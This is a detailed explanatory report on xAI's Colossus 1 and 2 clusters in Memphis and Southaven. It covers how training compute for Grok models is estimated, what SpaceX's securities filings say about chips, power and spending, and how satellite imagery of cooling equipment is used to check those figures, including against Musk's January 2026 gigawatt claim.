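# xAI's Colossus clusters in Memphis and the training compute of Grok models

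## The clusters, the company and how training compute is counted

Colossus consists of two very large computing sites in and around Memphis, Tennessee, which the American AI developer xAI built to train Grok, its family of large language models. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis. Colossus 2 is a later and larger group of buildings on the Tennessee-Mississippi border. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, has owned both sites since it acquired xAI in February 2026, and now rents much of their capacity to other AI developers.

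Outsiders follow the two sites mainly because of how much computation they can supply for training a single model. This computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP its developer used to produce it. Scores on standard tests tend to rise with training compute, so *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps records of AI models, treats training compute as a useful proxy for capability. Developers now seldom publish the figure, so most totals for recent models, including Grok, are estimates.

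### The company and its sites

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and announced it that July, with a mission to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Metz and McBride, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, 2023). The first model, Grok-1, came out in November 2023, and Grok-2 followed in August 2024. xAI trained Grok-2 on only about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard processor for AI training at the time (Hetzner, *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, 2024).

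By then xAI was already fitting out a much larger cluster of its own. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, announced the plan on June 5, 2024 in a press release titled *VELOCITY MEETS POTENCY*. The release described a "Gigafactory of Compute" in a former factory, subject to approval from a local development board and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal electricity company that supplies the region. Hetzner reported that the first 100,000 H100s went into service there over the first weekend of September. xAI meant to train Grok 3 on them.

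xAI started its second site by buying a one-million-square-foot property in southwest Memphis. The Greater Memphis Chamber's undated press release, *Expansion follows December announcement of supercomputer growth and tech partnership ecosystem*, announced the purchase, and Reuters' *Elon Musk's xAI buys new property in Memphis amid supercomputer expansion* (2025) dates the announcement to March 7, 2025. Neither gave the property a name, but it became the first building of Colossus 2. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025) reports that xAI bought an adjoining building in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi, at the end of 2025, while Colossus 2 was still under construction.

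In March 2025 xAI took over X, Musk's social network. SpaceX then acquired xAI, effective February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). People familiar with the deal valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX shares began trading on the Nasdaq on June 12, 2026, after an offering that raised about $75 billion, the largest ever according to a public radio report, KIOS's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026).

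The share sale produced better evidence about the clusters, because a company that sells shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission and is liable for material misstatements in it. Before 2026 the company disclosed most of its information about Colossus through press releases and Musk's posts on X, which the law does not require to be as complete.

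The AI business has also changed its name twice since the merger. Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) that it became SpaceXAI in July 2026. The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence* describes the second change, which followed a post by Musk on October 4. xAI remains the least confusing name because the developer used it when it trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 and started both sites.

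### Why training needs a cluster

A language model is a long series of calculations whose result depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers that are set during training. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model receives passages from a very large body of data and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training software compares the predictions with the real text, calculates how a small change to each parameter would have improved them, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, often ones with checkable answers such as mathematics problems, and the software adjusts the parameters to make whatever led to success more likely.

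Training a leading model takes far too much computation for a handful of chips. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 1,700 years to match the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Memory is also a limit, because an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, but a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, before training adds its own working data. Developers therefore split the model across a group of chips, set up many copies of that group, and give each copy a different share of each batch of training data.

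All the copies must stay identical, so at the end of each step, which typically lasts seconds, the chips exchange and average the corrections they have computed. The next step has to wait for the slowest chip, and if the links are slow, the chips sit idle. For pretraining, 100,000 chips on one fast network are therefore much more useful than the same number spread over ten ordinary data centres.

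This rule has exceptions. With enough fibre between buildings, a developer can spread a run over several sites. RL is also easier to spread out, because much of the work is generating attempts, which separate groups of chips can do with looser coordination. SpaceX describes its data centres in Memphis and Southaven as part of a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", and in industry usage "coherent" means that the chips can work together on one job. The combined capacity of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 does not show how many of their chips could join a single run.

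### Two ways to estimate training compute

An outsider can start from the machines or from the model. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

FLOP/s means FLOP per second, the speed of a chip or cluster. Utilisation here means model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. At an MFU of 40%, 1,000 H100s, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, would together perform about 4 × 10^17 useful FLOP per second. A 30-day run (2.6 million seconds) would therefore use about 10^24 FLOP.

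Errors in the four factors multiply too, so modest errors can combine into a large one. If an analyst has the right number of chips but assumes 90 days at 40% utilization when the run lasted 60 days at 30%, the estimate is twice the true figure.

The model method needs no knowledge of the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 2 FLOP. Calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, they are a small share of the total. Meta's Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, because it is not a mixture-of-experts model, and it was trained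 on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 FLOP by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

The second formula doesn't suit RL well. Generating an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about 6 more, but developers rarely disclose how many attempts they generated or how many they learned from. The hardware formula works for either stage if we know how many chips the developer used and for how long.

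For Grok, the chips are better documented than the training data, so compute estimates rely mostly on the hardware method. Epoch AI based its figures for Grok-2 and Grok-3 on training time, available hardware, and published material and statements from xAI and Musk. It classes both estimates as "high-precision", although much of the input came from the company itself.

When a developer reveals too little for either formula, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. It fits curves to the scores of models whose training compute it knows, then finds the compute that would match the scores of the model in question. In trials on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models such as Grok 4, which work through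 a problem at length before answering, because their scores may relate to training compute differently.

A model's training compute excludes trial runs, abandoned runs and answering users' questions. These also occupy the cluster, so no single model's training compute reaches the cluster's yearly capacity. When a developer builds two models on the same pretrained base, the compute used to train the base belongs in both models' totals, even though the developer trained the base only once. When Epoch AI counts models, however, it treats such related models as one. For example, it does not count DeepSeek-R1 separately from DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on.

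### Number formats and H100-equivalents

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits each number takes up. The H100's peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s is for 16-bit numbers, and it doubles for 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are less precise, so developers who train in 8 bits usually keep the more sensitive parts of the calculation in a longer format.

An 8-bit operation still counts as one FLOP, so switching formats doesn't change the total for a given model and dataset. It can cut the time by up to half, however, so an analyst who assumes the wrong format can be off by up to a factor of two. MFU also depends on the format, since 40% of the 16-bit peak is the same actual speed as 20% of the 8-bit peak. Nvidia's data sheets often list a peak twice as high again for "sparse" arithmetic, which skips some of the numbers, but large training runs rarely use it.

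Colossus contains several generations of chips with different speeds, so analysts convert its chip count to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak speed. Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 chips, from its Blackwell generation, count as about 2.5 H100s each, so 100,000 of them equal about 250,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion leaves out memory and networking, which also affect how much of the peak speed a training run can use.

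### Three measures of power

Electricity use is another way to estimate a cluster's size, since substations and gas turbines are harder to hide than chips. A figure in megawatts may refer to IT power, which is the electricity the computing equipment draws, or to total site power, which also includes cooling and conversion losses. Engineers call the ratio of total power to IT power "power usage effectiveness". At a ratio of 1.2, a site that draws 120 megawatts delivers 100 to the equipment.

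Nameplate capacity is the rated maximum power draw of the installed equipment. SpaceX reports this figure to investors, and it was 1.0 gigawatt for the two sites combined at the end of March 2026. SpaceX calculates it by multiplying the number of installed chips by the "all-in power draw" of each, excluding cooling and losses, and cautions that the result "does not represent actual power consumption or utilization".

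SpaceX attributes about 130 megawatts to the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The H100 is rated at 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest is its share of the power for the servers and network around it. Hetzner reported in 2024 that officials at the city's utility expected the site to use as much as 150 megawatts. The two figures are compatible because the utility also has to supply power for cooling.

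### From 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Grok-2 only a little more. Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, was the first model in Epoch AI's records above 10^26. The table shows how long training runs like these would take at 16-bit speed and 40% MFU on 1,000 H100s and on 100,000, the number Colossus 1 opened with.

| Training compute | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
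|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 months | 3 days |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 20 months | 6 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80 years | 10 months |

Some of these round numbers have legal force. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risks". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold about every eighteen months. It projected that around 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

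A run of 10^27 FLOP would take ten months on a cluster of the size that xAI switched on in 2024, which is longer than developers usually give to one run. This figure, from the table, is based on every chip working on the run throughout. To finish in three months at the same utilisation, xAI would need more than 300,000 H100-equivalents, all working on that run.

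## What company statements and securities filings say was built

SpaceX says Colossus 2 alone holds far more than the 300,000 H100-equivalents needed for a three-month training run of 10^27 FLOP. In the registration statement for its share sale, SpaceX described three clusters that xAI had switched on by spring 2026 and an expansion it expected to follow. The table lists them, with the power per chip calculated from the company's figures.

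| Cluster | Chips | Power | Power per chip | Stated build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first cluster | about 100,000 H100 | 130 MW | 1.3 kW | 122 days |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | about 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | 1.9 kW | 91 days |
| Colossus 2, second cluster | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 2.0 kW | 64 days |
| Colossus 2, next phase (expected) | at least 220,000 GB300 | over 400 MW | about 1.8 kW | none given |

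The first two clusters at Colossus 2 come to more than half a million H100-equivalents, and the next phase would double that.

SpaceX calls the chips "processors", which is ambiguous because Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module with two graphics chips (GPUs) and a central processor. The power figures show that SpaceX is counting single GPUs, since a standard GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws roughly 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per GPU.

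The table is incomplete. Its three working clusters total 560 megawatts, while SpaceX reported about 1.0 gigawatt for the two sites at the end of March 2026. Part of the gap is the rest of Colossus 1, which xAI doubled in size soon after it opened.

### What a filing guarantees

Under the Securities Act of 1933, SpaceX is strictly liable for material misstatements in its registration statement, so people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors and the banks that sold the shares. An investor who sues over a false post on X normally has to prove intent or recklessness. SpaceX therefore had a stronger reason to check the chip counts in its prospectus than Musk had to check those in his posts.

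The prospectus does not show that anyone outside the company counted the chips, and it carries the usual notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed on the adequacy or accuracy" of its contents. The legal protection is also weaker for forecasts, such as SpaceX's statement that it expected a next phase at Colossus 2.

SpaceX defines "watt" in its glossary, but not "compute power" or "coherent". Compute power appears to mean nameplate capacity, since the company gives 1.0 gigawatt for both. SpaceX also doesn't explain what it means by bringing a cluster "online", which could refer to the day the last rack had power or the day the whole cluster first worked on one training run.

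SpaceX claims to have been the first company to deploy a coherent gigawatt-scale cluster. For training compute, "coherent" matters more than "gigawatt-scale", which SpaceX defines as infrastructure "designed to generate, transmit, or consume approximately one gigawatt or more". A site can meet that definition before a gigawatt of chips is running. At the end of March 2026, the company reached one gigawatt only by adding both sites together.

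Colossus 2 grows in steps of 110,000 chips because of "the number of fiber optic cables that can be plugged into a central switch", according to a Musk post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Climbs Premarket As Musk Teases 3 Nvidia Chip Waves*. This suggests that each block of 110,000 has its own central switching, and that a run on more chips than that has to send data between blocks. SpaceX doesn't specify in its definitions how fast those connections are.

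### When the day counts begin

SpaceX gives no starting point for its 122, 91 and 64 days, but other dates narrow the possibilities.

Musk posted on X on September 2, 2024 that xAI had brought the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 online that weekend. A 122-day build ending then would have started about May 2, a month before the Greater Memphis Chamber announced the project. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the AI infrastructure newsletter measuredai, dates the opening to July, which would put the start in March. The dates may differ because "online" could refer to the first chips or to all 100,000.

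The 91-day count for Colossus 2 must have begun in April 2025 or later, not with the purchase of the building, which the Chamber announced on March 7. On June 30, SpaceX had only 0.4 gigawatts of chips installed at all its sites. Colossus 1 already had about 200,000 chips of the H100 generation, which account for 260 megawatts at 1.3 kilowatts each. Even if SpaceX rounded down from 0.45 gigawatts, at most 190 megawatts remained for Colossus 2, less than the 210 megawatts of its first cluster. xAI must therefore have finished that cluster after June 30, which is 91 days after March 31.

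By September 30 the total had reached 0.6 gigawatts, enough to include the whole first cluster. If xAI finished the cluster that day, the 91-day count began around July 1, almost four months after the purchase. That period probably covers installing the chips, or some other late stage of the work, and leaves out much of the work to prepare the building.

SpaceX describes the 91 days as "even faster" than the 122 days at Colossus 1. That comparison is valid only if both counts begin at the same stage, and the count for Colossus 1 began before the project was public. The 64 days for the second cluster are harder to interpret because the count could start when the first cluster was completed or when work on the second began, which may have been before the first was finished.

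### How xAI built so quickly

xAI built Colossus quickly, even allowing for the fact that it started with existing buildings. SpaceX compares its build times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on undeveloped land, which includes the time needed to put up the building. The former Electrolux factory already had a shell, and measuredai describes all three buildings in the complex in early 2026 as reused industrial sites, totalling about 2.6 million square feet. The comparison shows how much time reuse can save, but it is a poor measure of how fast xAI works compared with other builders.

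Getting power is often the slowest part of opening a new data centre, because a utility may need years to build substations and lines. xAI started with temporary gas turbines and batteries on site and added grid power as it became available. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* summarises work by SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, whose analysts say SpaceX now begins some buildings well before deciding how to power them.

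Suppliers wire the Blackwell-generation chips together in racks of 72 and test them at the factory, so crews on site mainly have to connect power, cooling pipes and network cables. A block of 110,000 chips needs about 1,530 of these racks. Liquid cooling also makes a reused building more practical. Liquid removes heat from a small space much better than air does, so xAI can pack the chips densely and keep the cables between them short.

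xAI built the network with Ethernet, the standard technology for connecting computers, rather than InfiniBand, a more specialised system common in supercomputers. Ordinary Ethernet slows down when thousands of chips send data at once, so xAI uses Spectrum-X, Nvidia's version for AI clusters, which spreads the traffic more evenly. According to *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, published by Introl, a supplier of data-centre services, Spectrum-X reaches 95% of the theoretical data rate, compared with 60% for traditional Ethernet. These figures describe only data transfer, not the share of time the chips spend on useful calculations.

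The repeated design also speeds up construction, because once xAI had worked out one block of 110,000 chips, it could order the same racks and cables again. According to Introl, xAI doubled Colossus 1 from 100,000 chips to 200,000 in only 92 days. The work still takes a lot of people. In October 2026 SpaceX offered employees a 20% pay premium for six-week assignments in Memphis and Southaven, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026), which cites an internal email seen by Business Insider.

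### From a planned 550,000 chips to an installed 550,000

Sources agree closely on the chips at Colossus 1. Musk listed 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s there in a post on September 25, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, so the whole site comes to about 275,000 H100-equivalents. A year earlier, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) gave nearly the same mix and put the site's power at about 300 megawatts. SpaceX's figure for power per chip implies a total of 317 megawatts, close enough to suggest that the chip counts and the power figures describe the same equipment.

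The usual figure for Colossus 2, 550,000 GPUs, circulated long before the chips were in place. In July 2025, the Russian technology site Astera described a Colossus 2 with 550,000 GB200s and GB300s in *xAI представила Colossus 2* ("xAI presents Colossus 2"). That many chips would draw more than a gigawatt. SpaceX later reported that all its sites together totaled 0.4 gigawatts at the end of June 2025 and 0.6 gigawatts at the end of September, so 550,000 was still a plan in July.

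News sites kept repeating the 550,000 figure as a count of installed chips. Wccftech's *SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 over its mish mash of GPUs* (2026) gave more than 550,000 as the current number in June 2026, but SpaceX's June 1 filing had listed only 220,000 chips online at Colossus 2 and at least 220,000 more on the way.

By then, however, the plan had nearly been carried out. Colossus 1 accounts for about 0.32 gigawatts of SpaceX's total, and the GB200s at Colossus 2 account for another 0.21. Subtracting both from the total and dividing the remainder by 2 kilowatts per chip gives a rough number of GB300s.

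| Date | Reported capacity, both sites | Chips at Colossus 2 that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 (probable date) | 0.7 GW | 110,000 GB200 and 110,000 GB300 |
| March 31, 2026 | 1.0 GW | 110,000 GB200 and 220,000 GB300 |
| June 30, 2026 | 1.4 GW | 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 |
| September 30, 2026 | 1.7 GW | 110,000 GB200 and about 590,000 GB300 |

The row for June 30 adds up to 550,000 chips, in the exact mix Musk gave for Colossus 2 in September. SpaceX rounds its totals to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so each result could be off by about 25,000 chips, much less than one block of 110,000. The 550,000 figure therefore became a fair count of installed chips around mid-2026, a year after it first appeared. The same arithmetic gives Colossus 2 about 0.65 gigawatts at the end of March, well below the one gigawatt Musk claimed in January.

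At 2.5 H100s per chip, 550,000 chips are equivalent to nearly 1.4 million H100s. That is four times the number needed for a three-month training run of 10^27 FLOP, without subtracting the chips that other companies rent.

### Capacity and forecasts in 2026

The earliest figure in the table, 0.7 gigawatts for the two sites, comes from SpaceX's *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company sent to the regulator on March 30, before it made its plans public. The draft still calls Colossus 2 "MACROHARD". Most of its operating figures are for December 31, 2025, so the power figure probably is too.

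On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) reported 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of June, up from 0.4 gigawatts a year earlier. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, expected more than 2 gigawatts by the end of the year. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports that capacity reached 1.7 gigawatts on September 30. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026) reports that the year-end forecast rose to around 3 gigawatts.

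The September figure also shows that nameplate capacity can include chips not yet available for training. In his September 25 post, Musk wrote that Colossus 2 had 440,000 GB300s and that another 220,000 would be fully operational the following week. Five days after the post, SpaceX's nameplate capacity was high enough to include about 150,000 of the additional 220,000.

Musk expected a second batch of 220,000 GB300s in November and a third by late December "if we get lucky". All three batches would bring the two sites to 1.44 million chips and about 2.7 gigawatts, or about 2.3 gigawatts without the third. The forecast of 3 gigawatts therefore depends on the third batch arriving on time and on further capacity that Musk did not list.

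Most news since October has been about plans. In August, Musk told investors that SpaceX's total at the end of 2027 might be closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5. By the autumn he was "highly confident" of adding 10 gigawatts in 2027 alone, according to the November article in Tom's Hardware. The article refers to an existing 3 gigawatts, but that figure was the forecast for the end of 2026. Its latest count of working chips at Colossus 2 was 550,000, from September. Photographs showed new buildings on ground that had been bare a few months earlier, but not whether the buildings contained any racks.

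### What SpaceX has spent

Capital spending on AI has grown along with the capacity. According to SpaceX, it was $0.5 billion in 2023, $5.6 billion in 2024 and $12.7 billion in 2025. In 2026, it was $7.7 billion in the first quarter and roughly $15.8 billion in the second. In the third quarter, it was $16.4 billion, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*.

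These sums total about $40 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than twice the total for the previous three years. Installed capacity grew by about one gigawatt in that time. The comparison is rough because SpaceX pays for some chips before it installs them, but $40 billion per gigawatt is in the middle of the $30–50 billion range that Hargreaves Lansdown gives for the full cost.

In its March draft, SpaceX put the cost of "data center construction" for Colossus 2's first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, less than a quarter of an industry benchmark of $12.3 million. For 430 megawatts, this comes to about $1.2 billion.

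SpaceX's figure of $2.7 million per megawatt cannot include the chips. Epoch AI (2026) put the cost of Colossus 2 at $9.1 billion when the site had 239 megawatts of IT power, or $38 million per megawatt. SpaceX's figure is about 7% of that, which is plausible for converting a building and installing its wiring and cooling. SpaceX did not say whether the figure includes buying the building or the equipment that generates power on site. Leaving out either would make the cost look lower relative to the benchmark, as would renting turbines instead of buying them.

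SpaceX removed the $2.7 million figure from the public version of the filing without giving a reason, and wrote only that its construction costs were "considerably lower" than industry benchmarks. The figure therefore lacks the legal backing that the chip counts have.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* compared the figure with the $1.25 billion a month that the AI developer Anthropic pays for computing capacity, and suggested that SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month. The comparison leaves out the chips, by far the largest cost. On the August call, Johnsen said new computing equipment pays for itself in less than a year.

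Reports conflict on SpaceX's plans for capital spending in the last quarter of 2026. KSL reported that total spending would stay near the third quarter's $19.6 billion, while Hargreaves Lansdown gave a forecast of $35–40 billion. The higher figure fits the construction plans better, since going from 1.7 to 3 gigawatts would cost about $50 billion at the rate SpaceX has been paying. At the same rate, the 10 gigawatts planned for 2027 would cost about $400 billion. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that before the third-quarter results, analysts expected SpaceX's capital spending on all its businesses to reach $197 billion in 2028.

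## What satellite images show about size and timing

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. At sites as large as Colossus, most of the cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis use these photographs to estimate how many chips a site can run. Their estimates provide a check on SpaceX's own numbers and are most useful for dates, because SpaceX reports its capacity only at the end of each quarter.

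### From an image to a number of chips

The calculation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with identifying the cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses Colossus 1 as an example and explains how to tell types of cooling equipment apart. Air-cooled chillers are box-shaped units with many small fans on top, while cooling towers have a few much larger fans in a row. Backup generators also look like rows of boxes, but they have no fans.

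Epoch AI then estimates how much heat each cooling unit can remove, using a statistical model fitted to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans. For seven cooling towers at a Google data centre in Omaha, each with two 5.5-metre fans, it predicted 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit for the site converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

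The next step turns cooling into electricity:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. To get a site's total power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others.

The last step turns electricity into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

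The power per chip includes the chip's share of its server, plus 14% for the other computing equipment in the building. SpaceX's figures imply 1.9 kilowatts for each GB200, or about 2.2 kilowatts with the extra 14%. In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. If all of that was IT power, it would support about 92,000 GB200s. SpaceX later reported about 110,000, so an estimate from the image alone would have been 16% too low.

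Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, and the type makes a large difference to computing capacity. By Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, 239 megawatts could run either 110,000 GB200s, equivalent to 278,000 H100s, or only about 172,000 H100s. Epoch AI usually infers the type from records of which company owned which chips at the time, but Musk and SpaceX had disclosed the types in Colossus.

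When a company also discloses how many chips it has, Epoch AI estimates power by multiplying the number of chips by the power per chip. It trusts this method more than the cooling model and uses the cooling equipment as a check.

### How far off the estimates can be

A cooling unit's real capacity depends on how fast its fans turn, which a photograph doesn't show. According to Epoch AI, this alone could make the true figure twice the estimate or half of it. In practice the errors have been smaller. Epoch AI's model was almost exactly right in the two cases where the true cooling capacity became known, and elsewhere its results fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model on those same cases, so the results probably overstate its accuracy. More broadly, Epoch AI estimates that four out of five of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the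 truth.

Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

A finished row of chillers also looks much the same whether the building beside it is empty or full of working chips. Analysts look for indirect signs, such as cables running from a substation to the building, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones. Even so, the estimates are closer to the number of chips a site could run than to the number it is running.

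Dates are uncertain because detailed images are infrequent. For example, Epoch AI has no dated entry for Colossus 2 between October 19, 2025 and January 13, 2026, so anything xAI finished in those twelve weeks first appears in the January entry. Epoch AI also notes that companies differ in what they call "operational".

The Federation of American Scientists says Epoch AI's cooling estimates for Colossus 1 range from roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. Estimates with a range that wide are enough to detect a large exaggeration, but not to determine whether xAI has installed one more block of 110,000 chips.

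### Colossus 1

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) starts with an image from April 24, 2024, in which a new road marks the beginning of construction. Musk announced the first 100,000 chips 131 days later, on September 2, so SpaceX's 122-day build time covers nearly all the work visible in the satellite images.

Epoch AI estimates that the site had 25,000 H100-equivalents by August 11 and 100,000 by September 2, with 139 megawatts of IT power. It reached 200,000 and 278 megawatts in February 2025, then 276,000 and 340 megawatts in July, after xAI added 30,000 GB200s. Epoch calculated most of these figures from chip counts that Musk had published. The estimate of 278 megawatts, for example, is 200,000 chips at 1.39 kilowatts each.

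Satellite images showed that by September 2025 xAI had removed some of the chillers, while the large cooling towers that would replace them were still under construction. Epoch AI therefore cut its estimate to 209,000 H100-equivalents and 268 megawatts, then restored the higher figures from November 7, a date based on the expected completion of a third substation. An image from February 2026 showed the substation connected and the cooling towers providing all the cooling.

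According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 was the world's largest AI data centre from September 2024 until June 2025, when Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana reached 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic, which now rents Colossus 1, puts it at more than 220,000 chips and more than 300 megawatts. Anthropic is paying for the chips, so its figures are useful support for Musk's counts.

### Colossus 2

The best independent evidence for the size of Colossus 2 comes from Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who counted 119 chillers in an image from August 22, 2025. They estimated the cooling capacity at roughly 200 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 GB200s. SpaceX's registration statement for its share sale, which became public about eight months after SemiAnalysis published its estimate, gave almost the same figures for the first cluster. SemiAnalysis also follows the supply chain, so its chip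 count may not come from the chillers alone.

Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image taken 17 days later, a difference of only two. The table lists the main steps in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

| Date | What the images show | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Land clearing beside the existing building | 0 | 0 |
| October 19, 2025 | Batteries in place, gas turbines apparently connected | 239 MW | 278,000 |
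| January 13, 2026 | First array of air-cooled condensers almost complete | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 6, 2026 | First array running, second about half built | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 15, 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW, third building half roofed | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| February 25, 2027 (projection) | Third building complete | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

xAI took 233 days to get from the first land clearing to the state in the October image, which Epoch AI matches to the first cluster. SpaceX's 91 days for that cluster therefore cover less than half of the work visible from above, unlike the 122 days at Colossus 1.

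The power figures in the table come from the filing, not from satellite images. SpaceX's figures for the first two clusters and the next phase add up to running totals of 210, 430 and 830 megawatts. Adding Epoch AI's 14% for other equipment gives 239, 490 and 946 megawatts, which are the figures in the table. The H100-equivalents likewise match SpaceX's 110,000, 220,000 and 440,000 chips. Epoch AI used the images mainly to decide when each cluster was ready and to check that the site had enough cooling and power for it.

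According to the June entry, the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900, which are 10% and 5% below the figure of 946. Given the uncertainty of the cooling model, both results are consistent with SpaceX's numbers, but they would also be consistent with a site that had 40,000 fewer chips.

### The gigawatt claim of January 2026

On January 17, 2026, Musk posted on X that Colossus 2 was operational. He called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and added, "Upgrades to 1.5GW in April." Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer* took the post literally and reported that about 550,000 GB200s and GB300s were already in use.

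Epoch AI disagreed in a post two days later, writing that the site was running but probably would not reach one gigawatt until May. It said the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power, "even in winter conditions". ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026) ("Elon Musk exaggerated again") reproduces both this post and Musk's. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* put the cooling capacity at 350 megawatts.

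Colossus 2 was not running a gigawatt of chips in January. Epoch AI had an image from January 13, only four days before Musk's post, and xAI could not have added enough cooling in that time. Even if the true cooling capacity were twice the estimate, the largest error Epoch AI considers possible, the site could have removed only 700 megawatts of heat.

Musk may have meant something else by a gigawatt, and several other readings are possible:

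- **Total site power.** Including cooling and losses raises Epoch AI's 239 megawatts to about 335.
- **Both sites together.** Epoch AI's estimates for January add up to 579 megawatts. SpaceX's own figure from about that time was 0.7 gigawatts.
- **Power generation.** Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, from a firm that tracks energy projects, lists 27 turbines with 495 megawatts at the power plant for Colossus 2 in late 2025. SemiAnalysis put the site's generating capacity at 0.4 gigawatts in January, as Tom's Hardware reported.
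- **Planned size.** Colossus 2 was operational in the sense that its first cluster was working, and xAI did intend the site to exceed a gigawatt.

The combined power supply of both sites comes closest to a gigawatt. Cleanview counted about 500 megawatts of grid and turbine power at Colossus 1 in May 2026. If that supply was already in place in January, the two sites together had almost exactly one gigawatt. But that total includes power the chips were not using, and Musk's post was about a training cluster at Colossus 2.

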